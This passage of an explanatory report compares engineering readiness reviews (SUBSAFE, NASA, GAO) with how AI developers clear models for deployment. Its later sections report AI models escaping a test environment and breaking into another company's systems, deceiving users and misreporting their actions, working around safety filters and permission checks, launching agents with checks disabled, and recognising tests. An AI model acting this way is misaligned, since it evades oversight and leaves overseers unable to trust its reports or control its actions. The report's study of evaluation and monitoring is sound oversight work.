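3. The program manager presents it to a certifying official with the other two offices in the room. Any of them can stop the process until someone resolves a problem.
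4. The submarine goes on sea trials, and a second review follows before the Navy allows unrestricted use.

The technical authority decides on waivers, so a program manager who is running late can't grant one. Auditors inspect a sample of the equipment on each submarine as well as the records. They also audit the shipyards and the Navy's own headquarters. If mechanics open a certified system, they have to produce new evidence before it counts as certified again.

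The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this with the shuttle program and found that NASA waived its requirements more easily. The shuttle program also controlled its own engineering and safety work, so its readiness review was less independent than it was supposed to be.

### One loss in forty years

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the next 40 years, up to Sullivan's testimony, it lost one, the Scorpion, which had not been through SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about 13, and the chance of losing at most one would have been about 1 in 40,000.

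Submarines clearly became safer, but SUBSAFE wasn't necessarily the reason. A comparison that begins in 1946 is fairer, because the years before that include primitive boats and two world wars, when the Navy trained crews in a hurry. From 1946 to 1963, the Navy lost three submarines: Cochino after a battery explosion, Stickleback after a collision, and Thresher. Scorpion brings the total to four losses in 58 years, three of them in the first 18. If the risk had been constant, the chance of at least three of the four losses falling in those first 18 years would still have been about 9 percent.

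SUBSAFE wasn't designed to prevent battery explosions, and the Navy believes Scorpion sank for reasons the program would not have addressed. Although Scorpion was uncertified, its loss is therefore not good evidence that certification protects submarines.

The SUBSAFE reviewers' findings are better evidence, because they identified problems when the Navy hadn't lost a certified submarine in 20 years. In the mid-1980s, after audits found discrepancies in SUBSAFE work, the Navy's chief engineer appointed a group of experienced people to investigate. They found complacency "fostered by past success" and staff who had begun to treat standards as goals. A review that can reveal problems when there have been no accidents is much more useful than QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod safety case.

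### Thirty years of false steel tests

Objective quality evidence can also be forged. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, was the Navy's leading supplier of steel castings for submarine hulls. Its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, changed test results to hide that castings had failed, as the Justice Department's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) recounts. She did this from 1985 to 2017 for about half the steel the foundry made for the Navy, according to the Press Herald. Fox News' *Washington woman who falsified test results on Navy sub parts* reports that the Navy spent $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the parts and the risk to its submarines.

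Anyone who checked the paperwork would have found a complete set of passing results. The problem was not visible in the Navy's record of losses either, because the tests were meant to show that the steel would survive a collision or an attack, and most submarines never experience one.

Retesting a few castings would probably have exposed the fraud. If half the castings had false results, an inspector who chose ten at random would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking none of those. Another laboratory would have had to do the retesting, though, because Thomas was responsible for the results at the foundry.

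### Reviewers who don't need a launch

After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters. But GAO reported in 1990 that the safety offices at NASA's field centers still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. An inspector may hesitate to stop a program that pays for the inspections. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA still hadn't centralized this funding by 2003. The Navy's submarine programs, by contrast, don't let program managers control technical authority or its funding.

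The Board also admired how Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, handles disagreement. Its leaders encourage minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management has to do the critical examination itself. By 2003 the Navy had operated reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This excellent record doesn't prove that the risk is negligible, because even with a true risk of 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year, there would have been about a 5 percent chance of seeing no accidents.

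NASA created a formal way to disagree as part of its reforms after the Columbia accident. Under its program management rules, a team member who objects to a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. A dissent goes to the next level of management with a written account of the facts and each side's position, and the person can appeal as far as the NASA administrator. Managers then have to decide on the objection and can't just leave it out of a summary.

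The dissent process works only if people use it. The administrator heard the two officials who opposed the 2006 shuttle launch, but some people on the Starliner mission found it hard to press an opposing view although they had the same right to dissent. Worried engineers may also be tempted to avoid a fight by disagreeing but supporting the decision, which leaves the decision unchanged.

The US Air Force has its launches verified by a separate organization, the Aerospace Corporation, which is a government-funded research center. It follows each rocket from design requirements to flight and sends the Air Force a formal letter when it considers the vehicle ready. It has its own laboratories, so it can check the builder's analysis independently. The Columbia Board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches with this kind of review, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches.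 The review probably explains some of the difference, but commercial customers may have flown on newer or less reliable rockets, so the difference isn't a good estimate of the review's effect.

### GAO's knowledge points

An independent reviewer also needs to know what to ask at each gate. GAO studied successful companies and developed three questions for weapon programs: whether the technology is mature when development starts, whether the design is stable at the design review, and whether the manufacturing processes are under control when production starts. GAO calls these junctures "knowledge points" because managers should pass them based on what they have learned, regardless of the schedule.

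GAO has repeatedly compared programs that followed particular practices with programs that didn't. The table shows how much less costs and schedules grew, in percentage points, for programs that followed each practice, according to an earlier GAO analysis and a 2022 analysis of 27 programs.

| Practice | Unit cost growth: earlier | Unit cost growth: 2022 | Schedule growth: earlier | Schedule growth: 2022 |
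|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a preliminary design review before development starts | 46.7 less | 36.4 less | 34.7 less | 31.7 less |
| Release at least 90 percent of drawings by the critical design review | 50.6 less | 49 less | 40.0 less | 46.1 less |
| Test an integrated prototype by the critical design review | not listed | 26.4 less | 29.9 less | 31.4 less |

In the earlier analysis, for example, unit costs fell by 13.1 percent in programs that completed the preliminary design review in time and rose by 33.6 percent in the others.

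These differences are large, but the practices may not have caused all of them. An easy program can finish its drawings early and will also tend to stay on budget. GAO's first analyses covered only 15 programs in 2018 and 17 in 2019, and they examined eight practices. If none of the eight had any effect, and the tests were independent, there would be about a 34 percent chance that at least one looked statistically significant. The same practices have kept reappearing in later analyses, which is somewhat reassuring, but those analyses probably include many of the same programs.

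In 2022, programs that had followed the recommended practice of demonstrating their critical manufacturing processes on a pilot production line had larger delays than those that hadn't, and GAO couldn't explain why. If the favorable correlations for other practices were proof of cause and effect, this one would be too, so it's more reasonable to treat all of them as clues.

The design review result may have another explanation. A program that reviews its design before development starts has more information when it sets its budget, so it may set a higher budget and overrun it less, without costing any less. That would not save taxpayers money, but it would give decision-makers a more accurate readiness report, with a more realistic forecast at the gate.

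Programs can also meet GAO's criteria on paper without being ready. *Review and Analysis of GAO Reports on Major Weapon Systems* (McKeon, 2012) followed eight programs through nine years of GAO reports. Six had rated their technologies as mature and later had significant delays and cost overruns. Some of the reported percentages of completed drawings were exact multiples of 10, which suggests they were guesses. In many cases the percentage fell after reaching 98 or more, possibly because engineers had to redesign parts they had already drawn. Like other activity metrics, the share of drawings released counts flawed work as finished.

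### Gates that don't stop anyone

Even good criteria have no effect if programs can proceed without meeting them. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a 2007 assessment of 62 weapon systems, found that only 16 percent had fully mature technologies when development began. The Pentagon has since created a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for systems that should be ready to prototype or field within five years. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 18 of the 40 programs that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies when they did. Eight of those 18 are still on it, and seven of the eight still have immature technologies.

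Pentagon policy doesn't clearly require technology to be mature when a program starts. Under the policy, the route isn't for programs focused mainly on developing technology, but programs may use it to make a capability more mature. A program manager can thus enter with a laboratory prototype without breaking a rule. Eleven programs started without identifying their critical technologies. One of them, the XM30 infantry combat vehicle program, identified its critical technologies seven years after joining the route, and several turned out to be immature. Reviewers can't find a critical technology immature if nobody has listed it, just as NASA's reviewers didn't discuss a foam loss that managers had recorded as an "action".

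The results for individual programs fit GAO's argument. The F-15EX fighter program started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. Two hypersonic missile programs started with immature technology and have delayed moving to the next stage by at least a year. The program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines now expects first use 14 years after it started on the fast route. Installing new engines is a different job from modifying a fighter, so these cases illustrate the argument more than they test it.

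GAO also found that forecasts were slow to reflect delays. Among the larger conventional programs it examined closely, two officially postponed first use by about a year or more. Eight others postponed tests, reviews or production decisions that first use depends on, and GAO expects more first-use dates to slip. Until they do, an executive who looks only at those dates will miss most of the delays.

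Pressure to spend money quickly makes a gate harder to enforce. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) explains that Pentagon programs risk losing their budgets if they don't commit them quickly, so officials often judge success by how much a program has spent. The Navy ordered six Constellation-class frigates, under contract options worth over $3.4 billion, before completing the basic and functional design. In November 2025 it stopped work on four of them. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon require mature technology at the start of the fast route, or develop immature technology separately. The Pentagon agreed in July 2026, but it has agreed to many of GAO's earlier recommendations without fully carrying them out.

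### Forecasts from outside the project

Program managers usually forecast a finish date by adding up the remaining tasks, which leaves out problems they haven't thought of. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested starting instead with how similar projects turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed this into a method called reference-class forecasting.

Suppose a hospital expects to replace its records system in ten months. It finds 20 hospitals that have replaced theirs. Half of them took at least 1.4 times as long as planned, and a fifth took more than 1.8 times as long. The hospital should allow 14 months for an even chance of finishing on time and 18 months for an 80 percent chance, unless it has strong evidence that it differs from the others.

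TSB's consultants similarly used the pace of user testing so far to estimate how long it would take, though they relied on TSB's own record rather than other banks'. Their estimate was too optimistic, but much less so than TSB's plan.

The difficult part is choosing which past programs to compare with. In GAO's 2026 data, 43 major weapon programs that had reached first use took an average of 11 years to get there. That average is too optimistic as a forecast for a new program because it leaves out every program that never finished. The Space Force, for example, spent more than 13 years on a new control system for GPS satellites before canceling it in April 2026.

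A reference class also can't show whether a particular valve will stick or a particular radio link will drop calls. For that, a team might try a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularized. Before the decision, everyone imagines that the project has already failed and writes down why. At the ambulance service in the first section, the engineer could have written "two calls arrived in the same second", and the program manager would have read those words instead of the team leader's summary. Because the exercise asks everyone to explain the failure, raising a problem seems less disloyal.

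Premortems take little effort, but there is much less evidence for them than for the Navy's methods, and most of it is about what people think of during the exercise. Whether projects do better depends on what the team does with the list of problems it produces. If nobody tests the items, the team may even feel safer for having discussed them. A premortem also can't reveal a danger that nobody present knows about, such as false steel tests at a supplier.

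### What the stronger practices share

SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation's reviews have the strongest records, although there are doubts about whether these practices caused the good results. Both let reviewers outside the program examine the evidence themselves, and those reviewers' success doesn't depend on a launch. SUBSAFE also sets its requirements before the results come in. Video audits of surgery have some of the same strengths.

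GAO's knowledge points provide criteria but leave enforcement to the Pentagon, which wants the weapons. Formal dissent lets a specialist go around the program manager but doesn't set the standard the system has to meet. Forecasts and premortems can make a report more realistic, but managers can ignore them. These weaker methods are still useful, particularly for organizations that can't afford their own technical authority.

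Independent review is hard to staff because reviewers have to understand the system as well as its builders do. From 1998 the Navy's submarine and ship engineering command hired over 1,000 engineers to replace an aging workforce, but the net gain was only 300, and Sullivan worried about having enough experts to oversee future work. Reviewers can also come to share the program staff's views after years of working with them. The Navy responded in the 1980s by setting up a separate safety office and bringing in a senior group to examine the whole program, which suggests that the reviewers' own work also needs to be checked.

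Collecting evidence also takes time, and people can die because of the delay. Suppose new dispatch software would save two lives a month by sending the nearest ambulance. Another month of testing would find any serious fault, and launching with such a fault would cause 30 deaths. If the chance of a fault is 10 percent, launching now would lead to three deaths on average and waiting would lead to two, so the service should wait. If the chance is 5 percent, launching now would lead to 1.5 deaths on average, so the service should launch. To make the right decision, a manager needs an honest estimate of that chance, which a slide with 41 green lines doesn't provide.

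After Thresher sank, the Navy let submarines keep operating while they waited for certification, but the Columbia Board notes that it limited how deep they could go and how they could maneuver. A leak is less dangerous in shallower water, where the pressure is lower and the surface is closer.

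## What do AI developers report when they clear a model for deployment?

AI developers also limit systems they consider risky, much as the Navy kept uncertified submarines in shallower water. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. According to the system card, the form for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has "additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks" in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. But a submarine's program manager has to satisfy two other offices, while an AI company usually clears its own model.

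### The rules companies write for themselves

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before the developer proceeds. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what such policies share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and an intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate their capabilities.

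Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, relies heavily on Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all the company's deployed models. A new model can prompt an update between regular reports. The policy also covers publication, redactions and outside review.

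Anthropic (2026) writes in a log of changes that it remains free to pause development "even if not required by the RSP". So in some cases where the first policy committed the company to pause, pausing is now optional.

Under version 2 of the policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. These powers do not let the Trust reverse a decision. Employees can report suspected violations of the policy, or ask about them informally first.

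In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also run some tests without giving the model several attempts at a task and counting the best one, which can make a model look much less capable than it is. A model that succeeds in 20 percent of attempts has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and a criminal using the model could also try ten times. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush. NASA also relaxed its turbine-blade rule after failing to meet it, but Anthropic had a better reason, because a careful test is more useful than a hurried one even if it finishes three days late.

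OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Any new or changed system that might plausibly reach a danger threshold needs an assessment. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" threshold needs them during development too. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision.

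OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company was still applying the framework's thresholds in September. It also has a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, so outsiders who want to know whether a model passed need to ask which framework was used.

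Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its third version from September 2025, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company runs early warning tests to spot models approaching these levels. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, and internal councils review it before the model's public launch. The rule also covers large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google DeepMind publishes its findings in model cards and accompanying reports, and says it will tell the authorities if a model poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with.

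At all three companies, the people who can say no to a release work for the company or sit on bodies it created. NASA's and the Navy's reviewers were also insiders, so the important questions are who controls the reviewers' budgets and whether the reviewers can stop a release.

### Employees use the model first

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) argues that an AI agent used inside a company could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers, and that tests before a public release won't catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got out of its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Constantin reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

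OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes how the company now takes a model from training to release. According to a summary in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the process has three stages, and both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
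|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their daily work | The model's own behavior, filters for dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | The model's own behavior, filters, and investigations afterward |

The move to the second stage, internal deployment, may matter more than the public launch. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. Before internal deployment, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays past coding sessions to see how the model would behave. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to catch than one that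 doesn't.

The public system card comes only at the third stage, after employees have used the model on real work. OpenAI reviews the alerts from that period before release. This is good outcome evidence, similar to what CMS could have gathered from a small trial before it opened HealthCare.gov, although CMS's trial users would have had much less power to damage CMS.

The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold the model back. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, proposing to require structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues, but it treats a full safety case as an aspiration.

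### Sorting the statements in a system card

System cards mix several kinds of statement, often in one sentence. In the summary of its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues that the model is safe mostly by comparing it with the earlier Claude Fable 5.

| Statement | Kind | What it tells a decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ran "a set of pre-deployment evaluations" | Work done | Tests took place |
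| Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Fable 5 | Observed results, summarized | Across the tests, Opus 5 did no better |
| Opus 5 "shows no new concerning alignment properties" | Observed results and a judgment | Testers found nothing new that they considered worrying |
| Fable 5 poses "very low alignment risk" | Judgment | Staff weighed the evidence and chose a rating |
| A model this similar to Fable 5 is about as safe as Fable 5 | Assumption, implied by the comparison | The rating for Opus 5 depends on the rating for Fable 5 |

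The comparison is a sensible way to save work, just as engineers who have thoroughly examined one elevator can concentrate on what differs in the next. But a new model can be more dangerous than the old one without being more capable overall. Suppose it scores 5 points lower on nine skills and 30 points higher on the tenth, writing computer viruses. Its average would be 1.5 points lower. The summary also cites what testers observed of Opus 5's covert capabilities, so Anthropic doesn't rely on the average alone.

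The Fable 5.1 card's statement that safeguards "prevent" a model from helping with certain tasks is also ambiguous. It could mean that Anthropic designed the safeguards to do this, that they blocked every attempt in a test, or that they blocked most attempts. Describing the attempts and reporting the percentage blocked would make the meaning clear.

Anthropic's February 2026 announcement about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, contains an open item. Anthropic's policy at the time set a threshold for AI that can automate AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to argue that the model wouldn't pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective assessment than it would like. The determination is a judgment,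 and the difficulty is an open item because no available test would resolve it. A decision-maker who read only the determination would have missed the difficulty, much as the ambulance service's chief executive missed the lost calls.

Besides the misstated risk rating, Anthropic corrected smaller errors in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, such as the wrong setting for Fable 5's best result on a test called Vending-Bench. That error is trivial for safety, but a dated list of corrections, which the RAF's mechanics did not have for the Nimrod safety case, lets readers check whether an error affects anything they relied on.

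### Acting before the answer is known

When tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, the decision depends on whether safety or danger has to be proven, as it did on the evening before Challenger's launch. Anthropic put the burden on proving safety when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, under a stricter standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The standard makes it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and harder to get the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied it because it could no longer clearly rule out the need for this protection, as it had been able to do for earlier models, though it hadn't established that Opus 4 needed it.

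Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that month let the company add the ASL-3 safeguards while it did further assessment to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger ones. Anthropic could therefore release the model on time without first settling a hard scientific question. Some users probably had harmless questions refused as a result, but that is far less serious than helping someone build a weapon.

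Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version, which Anthropic logged as a minor revision, also excluded other sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state in less sophisticated ways. The first model held to ASL-3 therefore had to meet a slightly weaker standard on May 22 than it would have at the start of the month, though it may be unrealistic to expect a company to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model.

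With Opus 4.6, Anthropic again took a precaution without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. It had promised a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, said the company "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold. Waiting for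 that conclusion before acting would have delayed the stricter controls by more than three weeks.

Such precautions require more computing and slow development. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put its largest planned run on hold.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond users' requests without checking with them.

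Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* identifies two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether it did only what its user had authorized, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The second result is especially awkward for a readiness report, because a company that uses AI agents to build and test software depends on them to say what they did.

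OpenAI held the model back although its launch was close and it was supposed to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. CMS had much stronger evidence of trouble a month before HealthCare.gov opened, but it kept its launch date. OpenAI's decision was easier in one respect, because it already had a working model on the market and no law required it to release a new one in October. The decision is still good evidence that the company's alignment tests can stop a release.

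It's unclear what bar OpenAI applied to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI held the model back because of how it tended to behave, but the categories in the Preparedness Framework cover capabilities. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" includes neither a score nor a pass mark. If OpenAI's rule is not to release a model that behaves worse than its predecessor, that would be useful because it would stop the gradual drift that Vaughan described at NASA. The rule would also need a fixed minimum, in case the predecessor wasn't good enough.

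The public learned from the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had scrapped Astra 6.1, and OpenAI confirmed it later the same day. Outsiders therefore can't easily count the models a company has held back or compare them with the ones it released. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

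### What outsiders can require

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system exists in practice. That June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so a company can be held to conditions that the public can't read.

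California's law is less forceful but makes much more information public. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The state doesn't approve releases, but its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

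SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith. This probably does little about sincere reports based on the wrong measurement, such as the board paper that relied on TSB's test of one data center. Because developers must follow whatever framework they publish, the law also gives them some reason to publish a vague one. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) considers California's choices in implementing the law important for AI governance well beyond the state.

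The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, although the AI Act it supports is legally binding. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, normally before the model goes on the market. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, which makes it closer to a safety case than to a list of tests. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can request information, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

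Britain relies on cooperation from companies. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but says the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements. Companies can also invite scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors may see far more than a regulator who receives a finished report, but OpenAI gives them this access voluntarily.

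## How can an AI readiness report mislead its own authors?

In February 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report that rated the risk from its models as very low. In August it changed that rating to low, because it had discovered that filters against biological weapons had not been running for some users. In the February report, Anthropic had counted on a safeguard that it thought was working, and it doesn't seem to have concealed the problem.

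### Filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records that would have revealed the problem.

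Anthropic admitted that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The Nimrod safety case had made a similar mistake when it said that an area with no fire-suppression system had one.

Anthropic then used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to screen every message people had sent on these platforms. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from people testing the models' defenses. Staff read the 62 and found no clear misuse. That is reassuring, but staff saw only what Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the result depends on how well it detects dangerous conversations.

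Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have caused real harm, but it also concluded that it probably has more undiscovered problems of this kind than it had assumed. NASA's managers tended to conclude the opposite when they closed an anomaly.

### What a thousand clean tests can show

Surgeons who have tried a new technique without complications and AI testers who have seen no failures both need to know how high the true failure rate could still be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, recommends a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of *n* independent trials fails, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is at most about 3/*n*.

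The rule estimates the highest failure rate at which a system would still have at least a 5 percent chance of passing every trial. A system with failure rate *p* passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this is close to e^(−*np*), which equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in ten million similar requests at that rate |
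|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, or even zero, but the clean tests alone can't show that.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that, while employees were using the model, monitoring caught it working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases it launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. These behaviors occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions Anthropic monitored, so a test with 1,000 trials would have had at least a 90 percent chance of missing them.

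The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the model always responds to a given scenario the same way, they have only 50 independent trials and can't rule out a failure rate as high as 6 percent. If the program that grades the answers also misses half the failures, that limit doubles to 12 percent.

Real use also differs from the test. Most people won't look for a request that breaks the safeguards, but an attacker may try thousands of wordings and keep the one that works. A low failure rate on ordinary requests is therefore a poor guide to whether an attacker will succeed.

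### When a model recognizes the test

A test is also less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't mention the difference. It commented on being tested less often than its predecessor did, which by itself would have looked like an improvement.

Anthropic now also examines what happens inside a model during its behavioral tests. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32 percent for Claude Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. In a November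 post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Test results can understate or exaggerate the danger, depending on whether a model behaves better or worse when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of the situations it believes are real and never in a situation it recognizes as a test. If it recognizes 43 percent of tests, testers will see misbehavior in about 1.1 percent of them. If a later version recognizes 95 percent, they will see it in 0.1 percent. The later version will look about eleven times safer, but users will be no safer. A model might also behave worse in a test because it thinks no real person can get hurt.

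Anthropic discloses this uncertainty in its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. But a reader who sees only the overall rating will miss that limitation, just as the lost calls went unseen at the ambulance service.

### When the tests become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so near the top that it can't register further improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), describes measurement as a growing problem for public models in general. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

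By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the tests that Anthropic used to judge whether a model could automate AI research. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines in detail. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40 percent would therefore have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was zero.

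Five of the 16 didn't choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR had no evidence of strong pressure on them and considered this a minor issue. But rechecking only the alarming answers corrects mistakes in one direction. If a fifth of the 16 answers were mistaken, Anthropic would have corrected about one error among the five and left about two among the other eleven.

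One of the five participants never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so Anthropic overstated the result when it said that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and published separate reviews of the original and the anticipated revision (METR, 2026).

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment on its own tests and the model's public use rather than on the survey. Over months of public use, there had been no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. That evidence came after the release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model. METR also objected to the report's overall argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. An AI that did all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed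 up progress enormously.

A test can also mislead a report's authors if they discount only its bad results. In a test of how well models can run political influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but if Anthropic would have accepted a low score as evidence of safety, the test could only count in favor of clearing a model.

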